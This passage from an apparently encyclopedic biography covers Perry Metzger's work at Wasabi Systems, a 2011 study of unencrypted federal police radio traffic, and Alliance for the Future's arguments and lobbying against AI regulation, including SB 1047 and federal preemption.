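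Storage became Wasabi's main business. *The WHBA Project* (Thorpe and Briggs, 2003), a paper by two of its engineers, describes running NetBSD on a card that plugs into a server. The card let other computers use the server's disks over an ordinary network, and it relieved the server's main processor of the network processing, including IPsec. NetBSD normally gives each program its own area of memory so that a faulty program can't damage the others. Switching between these areas was slow on the card's processor, so Thorpe and Briggs gave up that protection and put everything into the kernel, the core of the operating system. In mid-2003 Wasabi launched Storage Builder, software on a small plug-in module that turned an ordinary server into a network storage device.

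By then the company had moved away from the promise Metzger made at the launch. Michaelson told OSNews that Wasabi had developed products and add-ons as its own intellectual property and licensed them to customers. Some clients wanted their code in the public source immediately, others kept parts of it private, and one wanted its code kept secret for six months before release.

Metzger was probably no longer in charge of Wasabi. He was still chief executive on 5 February 2002, when LinuxDevices' *Embedded NetBSD proponent secures $2 million funding* (2002) quoted him on the new investment. By April 2003, when he moved the Cryptography list off Wasabi's machine, he had a new company, Metzger, Dowdeswell & Co. He gave no reason for the change, and the exact date he left Wasabi is not public. There is no evidence of a disagreement about licensed products, though one would fit the timing. Little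 is known about the new firm's business.

Wasabi moved its base to Norfolk, Virginia, and lasted until mid-2009. StorageNewsletter's *Wasabi For Sale* blames the financial crisis. A large storage manufacturer had been helping to pay for Wasabi's next product but postponed its support, and Wasabi couldn't afford to bring it to market alone. Former employees kept serving a few customers while the company looked for a buyer for its software and a pending patent. It is unclear whether it found one. The code Wasabi had already given to NetBSD remained free for anyone to use.

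### Encrypted police radios

In 2011 Metzger was one of six co-authors of a University of Pennsylvania study of police radios. Another was the computer scientist Matt Blaze, who had found a flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994. The radios use Project 25 (P25), a set of standards for digital two-way radio with optional encryption, which police forces and federal agencies use in the US. *Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can’t Encrypt* (Clark, Goodspeed and colleagues, 2011) examined how secure these radios were and whether agents who relied on the encryption managed to use it. The paper does not specify who did which part of the work, so Metzger's contribution is unknown.

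The title refers to *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, a 1999 paper by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar. The paper found that ordinary users struggled to operate PGP, the program Metzger had held up to the Cypherpunks as an example, even though the software worked.

Whitten and Tygar had watched volunteers in a controlled test, but Clark and colleagues listened to real agents, because volunteers might not care as much about secrecy or face the same pressure to get a job done. Over two years, they ran receivers of the kind sold to radio hobbyists in two US metropolitan areas. US law allows anyone to listen to unencrypted police radio. The government doesn't publish its agencies' frequencies, so the researchers first spent months identifying those that carried sensitive operations, 114 in one city and 109 in the other. They then recorded unencrypted speech on these frequencies, sampled it each day and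 set aside harmless traffic such as radio tests. They kept no information identifying agents or suspects.

Most of the traffic was encrypted, but from March to May 2011 the researchers picked up an average of 23 minutes of sensitive unencrypted speech per day in each city. On some days, especially weekends and holidays, they heard less than a minute, and on others several hours. The conversations came from every law-enforcement agency in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, and revealed the names of informants, descriptions of undercover agents, surveillance targets and plans for arrests.

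The researchers found three causes, each responsible for about a third of the unencrypted speech:

- One or more agents had encryption switched off while the rest of the group had it on.
- The whole group had it off but believed it was on. Agents sometimes explained to a colleague how to turn encryption on and gave the instructions for turning it off.
- Someone lacked the current key, so the group agreed to switch encryption off. Agents then often seemed to forget that they had done so.

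The 23 minutes therefore include some speech that agents knowingly sent unencrypted. The researchers called the share of sensitive traffic sent this way "significant" but gave no percentage. The average is consistent with the "hundreds of hours" they reported for the whole study, since 23 minutes a day in each of two cities comes to about 560 hours over two years. It is harder to reconcile with their later guide for radio managers, which mentions thousands of such transmissions a day. At that rate, each would have lasted less than a second and a half on average.

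A radio with the right key played both encrypted and unencrypted messages, whether its own encryption switch was on or off. An agent with the switch in the wrong position could therefore still talk with everyone, and had little reason to suspect a problem. In two years, the researchers never noticed a colleague warning a lone agent who was transmitting unencrypted. Agencies also changed their keys every week or month because they believed this was safer, which regularly left some agents without the current key.

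The study also found flaws in the P25 standard that let an attacker with cheap equipment block messages, track radios or insert false speech, even when encryption was on.

Blaze argued in *Why (special agent) Johnny (still) Can't Encrypt*, a blog post about the study, that the radios were at fault, not the people using them, because the same mistakes were so common across agencies. His argument is persuasive, but he also said that one agency, the Postal Inspection Service, almost never sent traffic unencrypted, according to Nextgov's *Encrypted Federal Radios Can Be as Revealing as Police Scanners* (2013). If its radios were similar to other agencies', better setup or training could prevent most of the problem.

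### One-way encryption

*One-Way Cryptography*, a short companion paper by the same six authors, looked for a more general explanation (Clark, Goodspeed and colleagues, 2011). When a web browser connects to a site, the two computers first agree on the strongest encryption they both support. P25 has no such exchange, and the sender's radio makes every decision alone. The paper argued that this reverses the usual incentive, because a sender who mainly wants to be heard, and can't be sure that everyone has the right key, will choose no encryption, the setting that always works.

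They suggested that radios in encrypted mode could ignore unencrypted messages or beep loudly on receiving one. Ignoring them could be dangerous, since a call for help might come from someone without the key. They also suggested learning from email, where the sender also has to act without an exchange with the recipient. An online directory of keys can partly make up for this by standing in for the recipient. They presented these ideas as a starting point for research and admitted that almost nobody, "much less your authors", routinely used email encryption. Metzger had told the Cypherpunks to deploy cryptography themselves fifteen years earlier.

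### What changed in the radios

Some improvements didn't need a new standard. *P25 Security Mitigation Guide* (Blaze, Clark and colleagues, 2011) advised agencies to disable the encryption switch and set up separate, clearly named channels that were always encrypted or always unencrypted. It also recommended changing keys only when a radio was lost or stolen. According to a later update to the guide, Motorola had added an option to ignore unencrypted messages on some radios, though it was off by default.

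Progress was slow. Blaze told Nextgov in April 2013 that agencies had tightened their controls "only to a very limited extent". The abstract of the talk *It's 2019 and Special Agent Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (InfoconDB, 2019) reports "lots of sensitive clear traffic" on federal systems eight years after the study. The standard has taken even longer to change. The 2011 study had found that signalling sent alongside speech revealed which radio was transmitting, even when the speech was encrypted. In *P25 Standards Update & JLMRLTE (LMR-LTE) Interworking Update*, Lambrou (2026) reported in March that engineers were still drafting a service to encrypt this signalling.

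### The AI startup

Alliance for the Future, the nonprofit Metzger chairs, describes him on its website as the "founder and CEO of a stealth AI startup". A stealth startup keeps its plans, and sometimes its name, secret while it develops a product. As of late 2026, Metzger does not appear to have announced the company's name or what it makes. Such secrecy is common among young companies, but it means outsiders can't judge how much he stands to gain or lose from the AI laws his nonprofit campaigns against.

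## Alliance for the Future and the campaign against AI regulation

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) launched in Washington in early 2024 to oppose what it called "the escalating panic around AI". Accounts differ on who founded it. The Dynamist's *AI-pocalypse Now?* (August 2023), a podcast listing, already introduces Metzger as the founder, while Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* (April 2024) credits Chau. Metzger may have started the group before Chau came to run it.

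Chau, a former machine-learning engineer who studied pure mathematics, was the first executive director. He has since left, and Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page lists no replacement. Metzger's fellow board members are Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Guillaume Verdon, who runs Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Metzger also has an AI startup, so both he and Verdon could gain or lose from the laws the group campaigns on.

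Verdon also co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. Its early texts described the growth of intelligence as a tendency built into physics and said people should help it along. AFTF's manifesto does not mention e/acc and quotes the investor Peter Thiel warning against the belief that technology has a momentum of its own. AFTF thought politics could still stop AI, which gave it a reason to lobby. Verdon's seat on the board does not show that Metzger belongs to e/acc.

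AFTF is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. Such groups can lobby without limit for their cause and don't have to name their donors publicly, but donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It is unclear how much money AFTF raises or from whom.

In February 2025 a consulting firm, Hilltop Advocacy, registered AFTF as a lobbying client. Metzger campaigns to change the law, which makes him a lobbyist only in the everyday sense. Under federal law, a lobbyist is someone who is paid to contact officials for a client more than once and who spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Chairing a board that hires lobbyists doesn't meet that test, and there is no evidence that Metzger meets it in another way.

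### The manifesto's argument

Alliance for the Future published its manifesto on Chau's newsletter. One passage switches to the first person singular, so Chau probably wrote at least part of it. It is safer to read the manifesto as the organisation's view than as Metzger's.

AFTF bases its argument on the view that AI is a process, closer to mathematical equations or a programming language than to oil or shovels. It expects almost every company to use AI eventually, so an AI regulator would have to supervise the software, formulas and emails of the whole economy. AFTF concludes that regulating AI is as unworkable as regulating statistics.

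But a law doesn't have to cover everything called AI. AFTF itself notes that the field ranges from methods one engineer could write in a night to billion-dollar models, and legislators can write a rule for only the second kind. A finished model is also a distinct thing that a company can test, sell or switch off. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So a government can single out particular models, but Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer, which is the kind of blunt result AFTF warned about. Opponents also worry that narrow rules won't stay narrow. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, said of California's bill that officials "could move the threshold up or down".

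AFTF's next premise is that the law already forbids the harm people fear. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI. When someone writes a hacking tool in the programming language C++, the courts punish that person, not the inventors of C++. *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), AFTF's comments on the White House's national AI plan, adds that the country bans drunk driving rather than cars, and that the car industry might never have developed if carmakers had been liable for drunk drivers.

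The car is an awkward example, because the law regulates cars before any crash, by licensing drivers and making manufacturers meet safety standards before they sell anything. Punishment afterwards is also a poor deterrent if the harm is too large to repair or nobody meant to cause it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe badly designed experiments by AI companies that led that summer to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the US. The companies hadn't released the models involved, so no outside criminal had misused them.

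AFTF could reasonably answer that running a careless experiment is itself a harmful act, and that courts can punish the company for it. But that position is hard to reconcile with AFTF's other proposals. In its 2025 comments, AFTF said the law should not penalise the development of AI systems, and proposed stopping states from creating their own liability rules for AI. If legislators rely on punishment instead of prevention, they need liability rules that hold developers responsible when they are at fault.

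AFTF concludes from these premises that the law should punish misuse of the technology rather than license it. It adds that licensing would protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and may welcome a barrier against newcomers. This is usually called regulatory capture. Chau later supported this argument by quoting a speech by Vice President JD Vance in From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*. Vance asked whether a safety rule requested by a "massive incumbent" would benefit the public or the incumbent.

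In *AI #132 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this argument absurd when people use it against rules with a size threshold, since those rules apply to large companies and exempt small ones. The reply is that startups often build on models that large companies give away, so a rule that discourages a large company from releasing a model hurts startups too.

Later events have given AFTF more grounds for its suspicion. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all issuing "urgent" calls for regulation, and some competitors were pushing back. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration might agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation through which US stockbrokers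 regulate themselves. Large companies would clearly influence such a regulator. They might also be sincerely worried, and a rule that benefits them can still be a good one.

### The case against AI doom

Metzger argued about extinction by AI before AFTF's public launch. He and Askonas were the guests on the August 2023 podcast. Its description includes the question of whether "doomerism", an unflattering name for the belief that AI may well destroy humanity, grew out of science fiction or a concerted publicity campaign. The description doesn't give Metzger's answer, but it points listeners to his newsletter, *Diminished Capacity*.

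According to CSPI's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau*, Chau was not worried about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. He thought many people who write about it rely on flawed analogies and know little about the technology, and he feared that regulation would halt AI, as he believed it had halted nuclear power.

The charge of ignorance fits some commentators but not the most prominent ones. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who made modern AI possible, supported the Californian bill that AFTF opposed. Equally distinguished researchers, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, were against it, so expertise doesn't settle the question. AFTF also relies heavily on analogies. In its 2025 comments, it compares AI with kitchen knives, telephones and gasoline, and recalls how Japan shut out Western technology after 1603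 and was powerless when American warships arrived in 1853.

In the same comments, AFTF went further than Chau's complaint and dismissed most AI safety research as "rigged experiments" by a tiny group that wanted a particular result. It didn't name any of the experiments or explain what was wrong with them. The worry is legitimate, because a researcher can set up a test so that a model is likely to misbehave, but readers can only judge that case by case. The cyberattacks of 2026 were not staged to make a point about safety, but they fell far short of threatening humanity, so they don't refute AFTF's claim that the extreme scenarios lack evidence.

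### SB 1047

AFTF's first big fight was over SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* describe its main duties as the bill stood that summer:

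- Developers had to test whether a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure.
- They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm".
- They had to undergo yearly audits, report safety incidents and certify to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied.
- They could not punish or silence employees who reported a dangerous model to the state.

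The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and smaller developers.

Metzger opposed the bill under his own name. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from a technology trade group, lists "Perry E. Metzger, Computer Scientist" among the experts against it, without a quotation. The page lists AFTF separately, under "Industry Groups", although AFTF's manifesto calls the group the voice of "ordinary users, builders, and founders". Askonas objected on the page that the bill would make anyone who released an open model liable indefinitely for any harm a hostile user caused by retraining it.

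Chau and Verdon signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, but Metzger is not among its 228 signatories. In his message, Chau urged the governor to protect open research and the open distribution of software. Verdon wrote that regulatory ambiguity would paralyse small startups.

Wiener called the bill "light touch" and said the state's attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to test a model or reduce its risks and a catastrophe followed. He told startup founders who feared prison for failing to foresee misuse that the perjury clause applied to lying about a model's design or tests. The leading companies had already promised to test their models, but Wiener wanted a legal duty because nobody knew who would run those companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. He added that technology companies had threatened to leave California over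 its 2018 privacy law but had stayed.

Wiener had the stronger argument about small startups, since hardly any could spend $100 million on training a model. Askonas's point about open models was harder to answer. A company can't recall a model once people have copied it, so a duty to prevent later misuse might well discourage it from publishing one. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous the model is, which was what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

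The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. AFTF had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill did too much. It was also a small participant in a campaign that included Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so there is little reason to give it much credit for the veto.

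In a bulletin after the veto, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) told readers that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction by AI, had "written and co-sponsored" the bill. The co-sponsorship claim is close to correct. In California, an outside group that promotes a bill can be its official sponsor, and the center's political arm was one of several, along with the youth group Encode Justice. Sponsors often help draft bills too, but AFTF gave all the authorship to the center, the sponsor it most distrusted. Wiener introduced the bill, his office had started consulting people in the industry the autumn before, and a legislative committee had the bill's whistleblower protections expanded.

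### The comparison with encryption

Metzger had spent the 1990s arguing against government limits on encryption. In the SB 1047 campaign, the clearest comparison between those limits and AI regulation came from Jeffrey Quesnelle of the AI company Nous Research. He wrote in the letter to Newsom that the US "tried this with cryptography in the 90s", and that people now laugh at the idea of calling 64-bit encryption a munition.

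The comparison with encryption works best for open models. Like an encryption program, a published model is a file that anyone can copy across a border, so a rule against sharing it mostly binds people who obey the law. The comparison works less well for training models. Anybody with a computer could write encryption software, but training a model of the kind SB 1047 covered cost over $100 million and required many specialised chips, and a government can find the few companies that do it. Encryption also mainly protects its users, and the government complained that it protected criminals too, whereas supporters of SB 1047 feared that a model could give its user new means of attack.

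The June 2026 order against Anthropic resembled the old export rules more closely than SB 1047 did. It used export controls and applied according to the user's nationality, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### Federal preemption

After SB 1047, AFTF focused more on federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Its March 2025 comments warned that companies might face fifty different legal standards and suggested that Congress stop states from creating their own liability or licensing rules for AI, while leaving them some room to address "legitimate local concerns". That October, Alliance for the Future (2025) told the White House that the lack of a national framework was the "single greatest barrier" to AI. The other five requests were more routine, such as faster permits for data centres and easier access to federal data.

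AFTF then joined a coalition letter led by Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, which asked Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws. "The question is not whether AI should be governed, but how," AFTF wrote in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. This position is much more moderate than the manifesto, which compared regulating AI to regulating statistics. AFTF may have changed its mind, or it may only have adapted its language for Congress.

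Preemption is an odd cause for people who distrust central government. If one state passes a bad law, companies can move, as Quesnelle said his was preparing to do, and other states can learn from the mistake. AFTF answers that AI systems operate across state lines, so a company with customers everywhere must obey every state's rules wherever it is based, and that large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. Yet the largest companies also wanted preemption. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes federal instead of state regulation as the industry's agenda.

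The more practical objection is that Congress might cancel the state rules without replacing them. AFTF replied that a short pause would leave existing federal powers intact. But those powers are limited. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, concluded in *Generative Influence* (2026) that as of early 2026 Congress had not regulated AI "in any meaningful way".

AFTF also argued that heavy AI regulation in the US would help China. A Lawfare analysis calls it a fallacy that domestic regulation holds the US back, and links the idea to a belief in Washington that China can't or won't regulate its own industry. But China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023.

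Preemption has made slow progress. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the ban after opposition from both parties, as Fortune (2025) reported. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, though an order can't repeal a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a proposed framework. By then the White House had tried at least twice to stop state child safety bills, in Utah and Florida, according to The Daily Signal's *Pro Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026).

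Later that year Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had opposed SB 1047, backed a federal AI bill with his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan. Transformer covered it under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In August federal AI legislation was still stalled, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, while states continued to pass binding rules. By early November the big companies were still setting out competing proposals, and AFTF had not got the national framework it wanted.

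### Whether AI progress is slowing

In 2024 AFTF published an essay, *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, in response to fears of "recursive self-improvement", a cycle in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI, leading to almost unlimited improvement within weeks. AFTF wanted to answer people who argue that even a 0.01% chance of this would justify worrying.

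Nothing so sudden had happened by late 2026, so the claim of continuity has held up against the scenario it was meant to answer. The claim that progress is diminishing has held up poorly. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development, citing recursive self-improvement. According to *Holding up more voices in this big week* (Palfrey, 2026), the heads of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree on 12 September that it was time to moderate the pace. Palfrey took this with "a very big grain of salt", since the same companies had mostly charged ahead before. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the power of what they sell, but their worry in 2026 was about the speed of development.

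AI progress could speed up even if research has diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of an AI system's ability takes one and a half times as much research work as the one before. If a fixed number of people do the work, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and progress slows. But if AI does the work, and each doubling of its ability also doubles the amount of research it can do, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last (1.5 ÷ 2), and progress speeds up. Real research may not behave this way, because experiments also need chips, electricity and time, which smarter software does not automatically supply. So the dispute depends on how much of the work AI can take over and how soon the other inputs run short.

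### A small group in an expensive fight

AFTF's manifesto describes a "well-funded opposition" with billions of dollars. Within two years, AFTF's own side also had large sums to spend. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections), launched in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sludge (2026) reports that the super PAC claimed $125 million by February 2026 and that eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign.

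AFTF's website lists five people currently involved, three of whom make up the board. The others are Van Lindberg, an intellectual-property lawyer, and Neil Siefring, a former congressional staffer. AFTF's visible work is mostly essays, comments to federal agencies and joint letters. It can supply arguments and technical knowledge, but it has shown no sign that it can threaten a politician's seat the way Leading the Future can.

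Opponents of preemption also have money. In March 2026 conservative groups, including the Heritage Foundation, launched the similarly named Alliance for a Better Future to campaign for tougher AI rules, especially for children. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).
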